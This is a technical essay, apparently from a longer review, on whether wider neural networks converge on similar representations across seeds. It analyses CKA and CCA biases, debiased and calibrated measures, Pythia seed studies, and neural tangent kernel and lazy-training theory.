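The measured distance still fell as the networks got wider, so a small random sample of filters must capture much of what wide networks share. This is only possible if the shared activity is spread over many filters. The sample would nearly always miss a feature confined to one or two filters, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether wide networks agree on such features.

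### The 2019 experiment

Kornblith and colleagues gave every convolutional layer the same number of channels, so that differences in width would not affect comparisons between layers at different depths. CKA between networks of the same width approached 1 as the layers widened, and the early layers needed fewer channels to approach 1 than the later ones. One likely reason, which Wang and colleagues also pointed to, is the small size of the filters. A first-layer filter here takes only 27 numbers as input, from a 3-by-3 patch in three colours.

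Two networks can have a CKA close to 1 and still disagree a lot, as in the earlier example of networks D and E. In a separate experiment with narrow networks of 16 to 64 channels, Kornblith and colleagues found that the directions two runs shared were mainly those with the most variance, and that there were far fewer shared directions than units. Just before the output, the runs shared about ten directions, which is the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

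Networks also tended, as noted earlier, to resemble others of their own width more than the widest networks in the experiment. This would be odd if extra width did nothing except remove random variation. To see why, write the centered feature kernel of a network with width n and seed s as

$$K_n^{(s)} = M_n + E_n^{(s)},$$

where M is the average over all seeds at that width and E is what is peculiar to one seed. Let v be the average squared size of E, and let W be the largest width. The peculiarities of two independent runs cancel on average, so approximately

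$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{same width}} \approx \frac{\lVert M_n \rVert^2}{\lVert M_n \rVert^2 + v_n}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA}_{\text{with widest}} \approx \frac{\langle M_n, M_W \rangle}{\sqrt{(\lVert M_n \rVert^2 + v_n)(\lVert M_W \rVert^2 + v_W)}} .$$

Kornblith and colleagues generally found that a narrow network is more similar to another narrow network than to a wide one. The average kernel must therefore change with width, so what networks have in common differs somewhat from one width to another. If the average kernel were the same at every width and wide networks only had less noise, a narrow network would be more similar to a wide one, because the wide network would be a cleaner copy of what they share. For example, with M of size 1, v at 0.25 for the narrow networks and no noise in the widest, CKA would be 0.80 between two narrow networks and 0.89 between a narrow network and the widest.

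Similarity to the widest networks rose with width. But at the largest width, this comparison is the same as the same-width comparison, so the two curves must meet there whatever happens at smaller widths. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the networks are approaching a limit.

### Accuracy rises with width too

Morcos and colleagues found that networks that resembled each other more were also more accurate. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between PWCCA distance and test accuracy was −0.96. Because they had computed the distances from training images alone, they suggested that the distance could predict test accuracy without a validation set.

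Wider networks were both more accurate and more alike, so accuracy and similarity would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. This weakens the correlation as evidence of a direct link between them. The effective sample may also be much smaller than the 130 pairs formed from five networks at each of 13 widths. If accuracy and distance vary mostly between widths, there are only about 13 independent points.

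Morcos and colleagues did not run either of two tests that could separate the effect of width from that of accuracy. One is to hold width fixed and check whether more accurate pairs of networks are also more similar. The other is to stop training narrow and wide networks at the same accuracy and compare them then.

The other experiment has the same problem, because accuracy also rises with width in the kind of network Kornblith and colleagues used. Their ten-layer network with 16 to 64 channels averaged 89.4 percent accuracy, and one with the same arrangement of layers but 96 to 192 channels averaged 93.9 percent.

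Accuracy quite possibly explains some of the agreement, since accurate networks all have to separate the ten classes by their last layers. If it explained all of it, width would matter only because it improves accuracy. This explanation is plausible for the 2018 result, which concerns the final layer. It is harder to apply to the early layers in the 2019 experiment, which are furthest from the labels but reached high similarity first.

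Morcos and colleagues designed the experiment with a different explanation in mind. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018, a large network trains well because it is likely to contain a small sub-network whose random initial weights happen to suit the task. If so, two large networks might be more likely than two small ones to contain the same sub-network, and would end up more alike.

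The lottery explanation predicts this rise in similarity, but Morcos and colleagues never looked for the sub-networks. Testing the explanation directly would require pruning each trained network down to the connections it needs and checking whether the remaining sub-networks match across seeds. Other explanations predict the same rise, including the one Morcos and colleagues mention, that very wide random networks behave like Gaussian processes. The flat curve for individual neurons is also some evidence against the lottery explanation, because networks that share a sub-network should have some matching neurons. But a small shared sub-network would hardly change an average over all the neurons in a layer, so the flat curve doesn't rule it out.

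### The task and the optimizer also matter

Two other experiments in the same paper kept the architecture fixed. In one, Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and five on the same images with shuffled labels. The second five all had the same shuffled labels, but these had no relation to the images, so the networks could only memorize them. Both groups reached almost zero error on the training images.

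In the early layers, the networks were equally similar whichever labels they had learned. In the later layers, networks trained on true labels were much more similar to one another than the memorizing networks. A memorizing network was no more similar to another memorizing network than to one trained on true labels. At the output, networks within each group necessarily agreed on the training images, but only those trained on true labels also agreed on new images.

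Width and architecture are therefore not enough to make later layers agree. The networks also need a task that leads them to the same solution, which shuffled labels do not provide. Even with true labels, the distances in the later layers stayed well above zero. The paper did not repeat the experiment at several widths, so it leaves open whether wider networks are more alike because they are more accurate on new images. If wider memorizing networks also became more alike, better accuracy could not be the reason, because these networks have no such accuracy to improve.

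The task also affects agreement across seeds. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) used CKA to compare models from three seeds and found that agreement rose with the number of tasks each model had learned. For models trained on two tasks at once, the average CKA between seeds at layer 5 was at least 0.89 for every combination of tasks. Agreement probably rises because a second task rules out some of the representations that would have been good enough for the first, leaving fewer for different seeds to learn.

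In the other experiment from 2018, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights and at several learning rates. They used CCA to compare the eighth layer of every pair and found five clusters, which corresponded to the learning rates. One cluster was very different from the other four. Earlier work had grouped the same networks by how well they withstood having filters deleted, and those groups matched the clusters almost perfectly, so the clusters are unlikely to be an artifact of CCA.

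All 200 networks had similar training loss, and many had similar test accuracy. Networks can therefore be about equally accurate and still have clearly different representations, so the correlation of −0.96 can't hold in general.

The clusters also raise a doubt about the width experiment, because the same learning rate can have a larger effect in a wider network. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the width. A unit with more inputs adds up more of these changes, so its total input can change more. Batch normalization offsets some of this, but the wide networks may still have effectively trained at a higher learning rate than the narrow ones, and differences in learning rate alone were enough to sort networks into clusters.

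### Later studies that varied width

Few later studies repeat the width experiment, and the most similar ones give mixed results. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reports that wider networks had more similar representations on a small synthetic task. However, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reports that some layers of very wide image networks were highly dissimilar across seeds.

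*Contextures* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that agreement always grows with width. It compares trained networks with a common target, the functions its theory predicts they should learn, rather than with networks trained from other seeds. In three-layer networks, the match improved up to a width of 512 but was worse at 1,024 and 2,048. The paper speculates that larger models are harder to optimize. If that is why wide networks fall short of the target, networks trained from different seeds may fall short in different ways.

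The evidence for transformers is even more limited. Kornblith and colleagues compared ten translation models trained from different seeds, but all ten had the same width. Most recent work uses the Pythia language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended Pythia to ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten runs at each size. They compared the models' predictions for the next token (a word or piece of a word) and left the hidden layers alone. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

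$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\theta'}) = \sum_{s} p_\theta(s \mid \text{context}) \log \frac{p_\theta(s \mid \text{context})}{p_{\theta'}(s \mid \text{context})},$$

which is zero when two models give every possible next token s the same probability and grows as their predictions separate. They averaged it over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text.

For about the first 16 steps of training, all the models gave nearly uniform predictions. They then rapidly became more alike until around step 256, while they were learning how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, as they began to use context, they diverged. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, and the larger they were, the faster they converged. The smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started. Even at the end, the models disagreed more about rare tokens than they had before training.

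This is the closest thing to a width effect in transformers, and it goes in the expected direction. The result may even understate the agreement between the largest models, because the five runs that Fehlauer and colleagues chose apparently include an outlier, seed 3. Van der Wal and colleagues had flagged seeds 3 and 4 at the 410-million-parameter size because their training loss spiked and their accuracy suffered. However, the larger models are again deeper as well as wider, and models with similar predictions can have different hidden layers.

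The early peak is also a reason to be careful about using agreement to measure what networks have learned. Models can agree closely because none of them has learned much yet. Van der Wal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in multiple-choice answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards. They suspect that the models all began by choosing the same wrong answers.

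Van der Wal and colleagues concluded that hidden representations remain similar across seeds, but their evidence is indirect. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict linguistic information such as parts of speech from a model's activations, and found that the probes' scores developed in much the same way in every run. They also measured how much each run was still changing, using the angle between probes from successive checkpoints. Two models could hold equal amounts of information about grammar and stop changing at the same time, and still arrange their inputs differently.

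*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found a different pattern in individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in the text. It tracks when heads that attend to the previous token develop in Pythia models. This timing was more similar among larger models of different sizes than among smaller ones. But within a single size, the seeds of the smallest model were tightly clustered and those of the larger models were more spread out, so agreement across seeds weakened with size by this measure.

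Direct comparisons of hidden layers exist for some transformers at a single width. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine seeds of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, which has a width of 512. Without correction, a sparse autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructs the activations of another with a larger error than if it had returned the average activation every time. After a rotation fitted on a single batch of data, the autoencoder explains between 85 and 99 percent of the variance.

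The rotations look entirely random. In 512 dimensions, the expected distance between a random rotation and no rotation is √(2 × 512) = 32, and the measured distance is 32.0. The best reordering of the units reduces it only to 29.6, about what a search would achieve on a random rotation. The layers of these models come close to matching up to rotation, even though their individual units match about as poorly as possible. The models are only moderately wide, so substantial agreement up to rotation does not require great width, at least in the directions that carry most of the variance.

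*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), however, shows two-dimensional maps of layer 5 that differ between runs, even though only the seed was changed. The maps become markedly different early in pretraining, the main phase of training, and stay different to the end. They illustrate the differences but don't measure them, and they come from one architecture, so they can't show whether wider models would differ less.

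As with single neurons, none of this work compares transformers of different widths across seeds with depth held fixed. The 2019 paper is still a standard reference, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites it, among others, for its claim about widths. Computing CKA between seeds at each of the five Pythia sizes would provide at least a rough version of the missing test, and it would require no new training because van der Wal and colleagues released about 7,000 checkpoints.

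## How much of the rise with width comes from the measure itself?

A similarity score can rise as layers get wider even if the networks have nothing in common. Wider layers produce more numbers for each input, and with enough numbers some agreement will appear by chance. The share of the trend reported in 2018 and 2019 that could be due to chance depends on the measure, the number of inputs and how activity is spread within a layer.

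### More units than inputs

The problem is worst for measures that ignore invertible linear maps, such as CCA. Kornblith and colleagues proved that every such measure stops working once a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs. Let X and Y be two representations of the same m inputs, each with N units, where N is at least m and both matrices have full rank m. Let s be any similarity score that stays the same when an invertible matrix multiplies its first argument. Then for any third representation Z,

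$$s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).$$

To prove this, we add N − m rows below the m independent rows of X, each of length N, to make an invertible square matrix X′. We do the same to Y to get Y′. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′, which is invertible because both factors are. Then X′A = Y′, and the first m rows of this equation are XA = Y. Therefore s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

X could come from a trained network and Y from a random number generator, and they would still get the same score. With m or more independent units, some weighted sum of them reproduces any pattern of m numbers, much as a polynomial with enough coefficients passes through any set of points. (CCA first subtracts each unit's mean, which lowers the highest possible rank by one, so it breaks down at m − 1 units.)

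The theorem does not strictly cover PWCCA, because an invertible linear map can change its weights. PWCCA still has the same problem, since a weighted average of correlations that all equal 1 is also 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) confirmed this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, using random data with no shared structure. PWCCA approached its maximum once the number of units reached the number of inputs. Mean CCA peaked at the same point and then fell, presumably because it was averaged over all the units, while at most m − 1 correlations can be nonzero. Width hardly affected SVCCA, because SVCCA first reduces each layer to a small number of directions.

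### What unrelated representations score

CCA gives unrelated layers a positive score even when they have fewer units than there are inputs. Each layer of p units spans a p-dimensional subspace of the m-dimensional space of possible response patterns. Take a vector of length 1 in the first layer's subspace. Its squared components along any m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so if the second layer's subspace is oriented at random, each axis gets 1/m on average. The second subspace contains p of these axes, and so

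$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \rho_i^2\right] \approx \frac{p}{m}.$$

Two unrelated layers of 500 units would score about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs. If the layers differ in width, p here is the width of the wider one.

For linear CKA, the chance level depends on how the variance is spread rather than on the number of units. Suppose that each input's activation vector is an independent random draw, and let λ stand for the variances along the layer's principal directions (the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix). CKA compares two m-by-m kernels entry by entry. Up to a constant factor, each diagonal entry is the inner product of an input with itself, which is close to Σλ. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two different inputs, which averages zero and has a mean square of Σλ². Two unrelated networks therefore agree on the diagonal and nowhere else. If they have the same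 variances,

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{m\,(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{m\,(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 + m^2 \sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{d}{m + d}, \qquad d = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The quantity d is the effective dimension of the layer. It equals the number of units when all directions have the same variance, and it falls towards 1 as a single direction comes to account for nearly all the variance. When d is large, the off-diagonal entries of both kernels are tiny compared with the diagonal ones, so both kernels look like multiples of the identity matrix and therefore like each other.

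| Effective dimension | Chance CKA, 1,000 inputs | Chance CKA, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

If the two layers have different effective dimensions, the chance level is the geometric mean of their separate chance levels. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give nearly the same formula for layers whose directions all have equal variance. They tested the effect by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 columns with other random matrices of between 10 and 250,000 columns. Over this range, the formula predicts that similarity rises from 0.07 to 0.71, even though the matrices share nothing.

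Trained layers often have an effective dimension much smaller than their number of units. If the variance along the k-th direction is proportional to 1/k, for example, a layer of 400 units has an effective dimension of about 26, and a layer of 4,000 units has one of about 48. On 1,000 inputs, chance CKA then rises only from 0.03 to 0.05, whereas with equal variances it would rise from 0.29 to 0.80. Estimates of the bias based on the number of units alone may therefore be much too high.

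The bias also affects networks that really do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues analysed a model in which both representations mix a shared random signal with private noise, in proportions that stay the same at every width. The true CKA is then constant, but on a fixed number of inputs the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers widen. The same calculation as before gives the approximate size of the effect. If c is the chance level,

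$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{measured}} \approx c + (1 - c)\,\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{true}}.$$

With a true CKA of 0.25 and 1,000 inputs, the measured value would be 0.32 at an effective dimension of 100 and 0.85 at 4,000. A researcher comparing these values could easily conclude that wider networks learn more similar representations.

### Why PWCCA failed to find matching layers

In the earlier test of matching layers at the same depth across networks, PWCCA identified the right layer of a ten-layer convolutional network only 11.1 percent of the time, while linear CKA almost always did. Kornblith and colleagues left out the output layer, so always choosing the same one of the remaining nine layers would also be right 11.1 percent of the time.

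Chance agreement may explain much of this failure. Kornblith and colleagues say that some convolutional layers have more neurons than there are training examples, which suggests that they count every position in the image as a separate unit. Counted this way, the first layer has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 units and the last convolutional layer has 64 × 6 × 6 = 2,304. They ran this test on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so by the rule above, an unrelated smaller layer would have a mean squared correlation of 0.33 with the first layer, while two unrelated layers the size of the last convolutional layer would have a mean squared correlation of only 0.05. Every layer would then tend to score as most similar to the large early layers, whatever it had learned.

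The transformer results fit this explanation. All the layers in those translation models have the same width, so chance agreement doesn't favour any of them. PWCCA identified between 87 and 96 percent of layers correctly, depending on where in the layer Kornblith and colleagues took the activations. It beat linear CKA at three of the four places they tried. Transformers differ from convolutional networks in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

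The 11.1 percent figure casts less doubt on the 2018 result, which relied on PWCCA in a convolutional network, than it might seem to. Morcos and colleagues averaged each filter over all positions and always compared 128 filters from one network with 128 from the same layer of another, so no comparison had an advantage in size. But because PWCCA could not find matching layers in one convolutional network, its results in another need independent support. The 2018 result had none until the CKA experiment a year later supplied some.

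### Correcting the score

Since unrelated kernels agree only on the diagonal, the obvious repair is to leave the diagonal out. Debiased CKA does this. Let K and L be the two kernels with their diagonal entries set to zero, and let **1** be a column of ones. The estimator replaces each of the three terms in CKA with

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K, L) = \frac{1}{m(m-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(KL) + \frac{\mathbf{1}^\top K \mathbf{1}\;\mathbf{1}^\top L \mathbf{1}}{(m-1)(m-2)} - \frac{2}{m-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top K L \mathbf{1}\right],$$

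and CKA becomes HSIC(K, L) divided by the square root of HSIC(K, K) times HSIC(L, L). The first term in the brackets multiplies matching off-diagonal entries and adds them up, and the other two take care of the centering. The result can be slightly negative, and for unrelated representations it averages about zero. In the random-matrix test, debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout.

Murphy and colleagues also used CKA to compare two image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 photographs. When they shuffled the scans so that they no longer matched the photographs, ordinary CKA barely fell. Debiased CKA dropped to zero on the shuffled scans, and on the correctly ordered ones it was positive but small, mainly in early visual areas. A reader who saw only the ordinary CKA score could have mistaken it for evidence that the classifiers process images as people do. *From Layers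 to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) still defines CKA by the uncorrected formula and builds new measures on it.

Gröger and colleagues turned the shuffling test into a correction that works for any measure. They shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its response to one photograph sits beside the other network's response to a different photograph, and recompute the score. Shuffling destroys any real correspondence but leaves each layer's width and variances as they were. After 200 or more shuffles, they take a threshold τ that only 5 percent of the shuffled scores should exceed, and calculate

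$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25, the true value in the example above. For CKA, the results closely match those of the debiased estimator. Shuffling has the advantage of also working for measures such as PWCCA, without requiring a special formula for each.

They then applied the correction to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a well-known claim by Huh and colleagues (2024) that the representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models improve. They used 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images, so the layers had 0.19 to 8 times as many units as there were inputs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's ability. One measure, the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common,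 has a chance level of about 0.01 at any width.

| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Calibration barely changed the agreement about nearest neighbours but removed most of the trend in CKA. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on their overall geometry. They overstate the second claim a little, because a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend. All 204 pairs also remained more similar than chance after calibration, under both kinds of measure.

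Depth also biased the scores, because each pair of models received the highest score found among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to search. This probably explains why debiased CKA still showed a correlation of 0.65 before calibration, since debiasing each comparison doesn't remove the bias from picking the highest of many scores. The width experiments with convolutional networks compared layers at the same depth, so this part of the criticism doesn't apply to them.

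In a separate test on pretrained vision transformers, again with 1,024 images, the threshold τ rose with the combined width of the two layers (a correlation of 0.88). The effective dimension of real trained layers therefore tends to grow with width. Gröger and colleagues treat the models in each family as differing only in width, although the larger ones are also deeper.

Calibration is of limited use in explaining agreement across seeds because its baseline is no relation at all, which two networks that see the same photographs can easily exceed. Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs to two unrelated random networks and found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero. That can't hold for every choice of inputs and widths, because a wide enough random linear map roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, and two such maps will really have similar kernels. A calibrated score above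 zero rules out chance similarity, but it is not evidence that the networks learned anything.

### Chance agreement in the 2018 result

The 2018 experiment holds up well against these criticisms. Morcos and colleagues used 128 filters at every width, so the chance level was the same for the narrowest and the widest networks and could not have produced a trend. It was also well below the scores they measured, which rose from about 0.53 to about 0.72. With all 50,000 training images, unrelated layers would have a mean squared correlation of about 0.003, and hence a mean correlation of at most 0.05. Even if they used only a tenth of the images, the mean correlation would be at most 0.16. The theorem about invertible maps doesn't apply either, because there were far more images than filters.

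The weighting in PWCCA could still have contributed. The score is a weighted average of correlations, so it can rise because the weights shift, even if no pair of directions correlates any better. Suppose that ten of the 128 directions have a correlation of 0.95 and the rest 0.40. If the ten carry 24 percent of the weight, PWCCA is 0.53, and if they carry 58 percent, it is 0.72. Concentrating activity in the directions that already agreed would therefore be enough to reproduce the whole effect of width.

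Running unweighted CCA on the same networks would test this possibility. Morcos and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted CCA in their experiment on true and shuffled labels, and both gave the same broad pattern except in the last two layers. There, only the weighted version showed networks trained on true labels becoming more alike. The width experiment measured similarity at the last convolutional layer, so the choice of weights could matter there too.

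### Chance agreement in the 2019 result

The 2019 experiment is more susceptible to this problem, because Kornblith and colleagues used ordinary CKA and compared whole layers, so the chance level could rise with width. But they used the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 images, about ten times as many as in the study of vision and language models. With that many images, an effective dimension of 1,000 would give a chance level of only 0.09. A layer would need an effective dimension of about 90,000 to reach 0.9 by chance.

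The raw number of units could reach that level. If each position counts separately, a layer at full resolution has 1,024 units per channel, so 88 channels give about 90,000 units. The effective dimension is probably far smaller, because neighbouring positions in a photograph are strongly correlated, but Kornblith and colleagues did not report it. A moderate bias would change scores near the top of the scale very little. If the chance level were 0.29, a measured CKA of 0.95 would correspond to a true value of 0.93. The bias matters more at lower scores, where it could make the rise look steeper than it was.

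The rise is also hard to explain mainly by chance, because networks generally resembled others of their own width more than they resembled the widest network. Chance would produce the opposite pattern, since the chance level between networks of two different widths lies between the levels for each width. If the level were 0.1 for narrow networks and 0.5 for the widest, two narrow networks would score 0.1 by chance, while a narrow network and the widest one would score 0.22. Trained networks also scored much lower against untrained networks than against each other. This would be impossible if the chance level were already close to 1, although the comparison did not include the widest networks.

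The evidence is weaker for the claim that early layers need fewer channels than later ones to reach a high similarity. Early layers have 1,024 positions per channel, compared with 36 in the last convolutional layers. If Kornblith and colleagues counted positions as units, chance agreement could also rise faster with width in the early layers. The simplicity of early filters is still a good explanation, but ordinary CKA can't separate its effect from that of chance agreement.

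## Why could very wide networks agree without having learned anything?

Even after correcting for chance, two wide networks could agree without having learned the same things. Each network's feature kernel is an average over units with random initial weights, so two wide networks have nearly the same kernel before training. In the lazy regime, training barely changes the kernel, so the networks still agree afterward.

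### Why untrained wide networks agree

Take a network with one hidden layer of N units and no added constants, whose output is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\, \sigma(w_j^\top x).$$

Each a and each entry of each w is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor in front keeps the output about the same size as N grows, because the typical size of a sum of N independent terms with random signs grows as the square root of N.

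The feature kernel for two inputs is

$$K(x,x') = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sigma(w_j^\top x)\,\sigma(w_j^\top x').$$

The N terms are independent draws from one distribution. By the law of large numbers, their average tends to the expected value of a single term,

$$K_\infty(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\sigma(w^\top x)\,\sigma(w^\top x')\big],$$

which doesn't depend on the seed. At finite width, K typically misses this limit by s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of a single term. For ReLU units and two inputs of length 1 at right angles, for example, the expected value is 0.159 and s is 0.47. A typical error is then 0.047 at a width of 100 and 0.0047 at a width of 10,000.

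CKA depends on the squared errors, which shrink as 1/N. In the earlier formula for similarity between seeds, v is therefore proportional to 1/N, and for large widths

$$1 - \mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{c}{N}.$$

Making a layer four times as wide cuts the gap to about a quarter, so a gap of 0.08 at width 64 would become 0.02 at width 256. The constant c depends on the inputs. For the units' responses before the nonlinearity, c is d + 1, where d is the effective dimension of the limiting kernel, and a slightly more accurate formula for the gap is (d + 1)/(N + d + 1). The gaps of 0.08 and 0.02 correspond to a d of about 4.6. With a d of 50, the gap would be 0.44 at width 64 and 0.17 at width 256, and reaching 0.02 would take a width of about 2,500.

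This agreement is real, unlike the chance agreement in the previous section, so debiasing or calibrating CKA would not remove it.

The same argument extends to deeper layers, one at a time. Each unit in the second hidden layer sums many independent contributions from the first. By the central limit theorem, its response before the nonlinearity approaches a draw from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The covariance of this process is the limiting kernel of the layer below. The layer's units are independent draws from the same process, so their kernel again averages out to a fixed limit. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gives this recursion for networks of any depth, building on several earlier proofs. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (Lee, Xiao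 and colleagues, 2019) cites a bound by Daniely and colleagues under which the gap between the finite and infinite kernels shrinks as 1/√N.

In the infinite-width limit, the network's output is also a draw from a Gaussian process. But a CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten outputs, however wide its hidden layers are, so the randomness in its outputs doesn't average out. Two very wide untrained networks can therefore have almost identical feature kernels and still compute unrelated functions.

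### How training can leave the kernel unchanged

Suppose that the network above trains on a single example with input x and target y, using half the squared error as its loss. The output depends on the weights of unit j through

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\, a_j\, \sigma'(w_j^\top x)\, x ,$$

so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes these weights by

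$$\Delta w_j = -\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{N}}\,\big(f(x) - y\big)\, a_j\, \sigma'(w_j^\top x)\, x .$$

Everything on the right except 1/√N has a typical size that doesn't depend on width. Each unit's weights therefore move by an amount of order 1/√N. To find the resulting change in the output, multiply each unit's change by its effect on the output and add up:

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j}\cdot \Delta w_j = -\eta\,\big(f(x)-y\big)\,\lVert x\rVert^2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j^2\,\sigma'(w_j^\top x)^2 .$$

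None of the N terms in the last sum is negative, so the sum divided by N doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Each unit hardly changes, but gradient descent changes all of them in the direction that reduces the error, so their small contributions add up instead of cancelling.

The feature kernel changes even less than the individual units do. Each activation changes by order 1/√N, but the direction of the change depends on the sign of the unit's outgoing weight, which is random and unrelated to the unit's activation. Most of the changes therefore cancel when the kernel averages over units, which reduces the kernel's change from order 1/√N to order 1/N. In a layer of 10,000 units, each unit might change by about 1 percent and the kernel by about 0.01 percent, while the output goes from a random value to the correct one.

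Lee and colleagues measured these changes in networks with three hidden ReLU layers of various widths N, trained on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps. The relative change fell as 1/√N in the first and last sets of weights and as 1/N in the weights between hidden layers. It fell faster between hidden layers because a matrix with N² random entries has a total size proportional to N, while training changes it by about the same amount at any width. Their theory bounds the change in the feature kernel at order 1/√N, but the measured change was closer to 1/N.

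### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot and colleagues described this kind of training with a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

$$\Theta(x,x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p},$$

where the sum runs over all the weights θ in the network. It measures how strongly a gradient step on one input changes the output for another. For the network with one hidden layer, it is

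$$\Theta(x,x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \sigma(w_j^\top x)\,\sigma(w_j^\top x') \;+\; x^\top x'\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_j a_j^2\,\sigma'(w_j^\top x)\,\sigma'(w_j^\top x').$$

The first term comes from training the output weights and is the feature kernel. The second comes from training the hidden weights. Both are averages over units, so the NTK also approaches a fixed limit as the layer widens.

Jacot and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks of any depth. They also proved that, for a smooth nonlinearity and a fixed training time, the NTK stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit. They point out that the lower layers still contribute to learning in this limit. Each activation changes less as width grows, but the combined effect of these changes on the output does not vanish. The hidden layers help fit the data without changing which inputs have similar representations.

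Lee and colleagues showed that such a network behaves like a linear model in its weights,

$$f_t^{\mathrm{lin}}(x) = f_0(x) + \nabla_\theta f_0(x)\cdot(\theta_t - \theta_0),$$

where the subscript 0 marks values at initialization. For learning rates below a threshold, the real network stays within a distance of order 1/√N of this linear model throughout training. With squared error, the model has an exact solution. The error on the training inputs along an eigenvector of Θ with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), so networks from all seeds learn the same patterns in the same order. After long training, the output for a new input x is

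$$f_\infty(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1} y \;+\; \Big[f_0(x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1} f_0(X)\Big],$$

where X stands for the training inputs, y for their targets and Θ⁻¹ for the inverse of the NTK on the training inputs. The first term is the same for every seed. The bracketed term depends on the random function that the network computed before training, and it generally does not vanish as width grows. Two infinitely wide networks of this kind would have identical feature kernels and fit the training data equally well, yet still give different answers on new inputs.

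### Output scale matters as well as width

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this behaviour lazy training and argued that the scale of the output causes it, rather than width as such. If we multiply a network's output by a large number α, the weights need to move only 1/α as far to produce a given change in the output. Over such a short distance, the network is almost exactly linear in its weights. For squared error, their criterion for laziness is that

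$$\kappa = \lVert h(w_0) - y \rVert \, \frac{\lVert D^2 h(w_0)\rVert}{\lVert D h(w_0)\rVert^2} \ll 1,$$

where h(w₀) is the initial output, and Dh and D²h are its first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by α divides κ by α, as long as the initial output stays small. Even a narrow network becomes lazy if α is large enough.

For a network with one hidden layer whose output is α(N) times a sum over N units, Chizat and colleagues bound κ by a quantity of order

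$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{N\,\alpha(N)} .$$

When α(N) is 1/√N, as in the network above, both terms vanish as N grows, and the network becomes lazy. When α(N) is 1/N (the mean-field scaling), the second term does not vanish, and the hidden units can keep learning at any width.

Vyas and colleagues combine the effects of width and scale in a single estimate. They multiply the output of the 1/√N network by α and adjust the learning rate so that the output still changes at the same speed during training. The inputs to the hidden units then change at a rate proportional to 1/(α√N). By this estimate, a network of width 100 with α = 10 is about as lazy as one of width 10,000 with α = 1.

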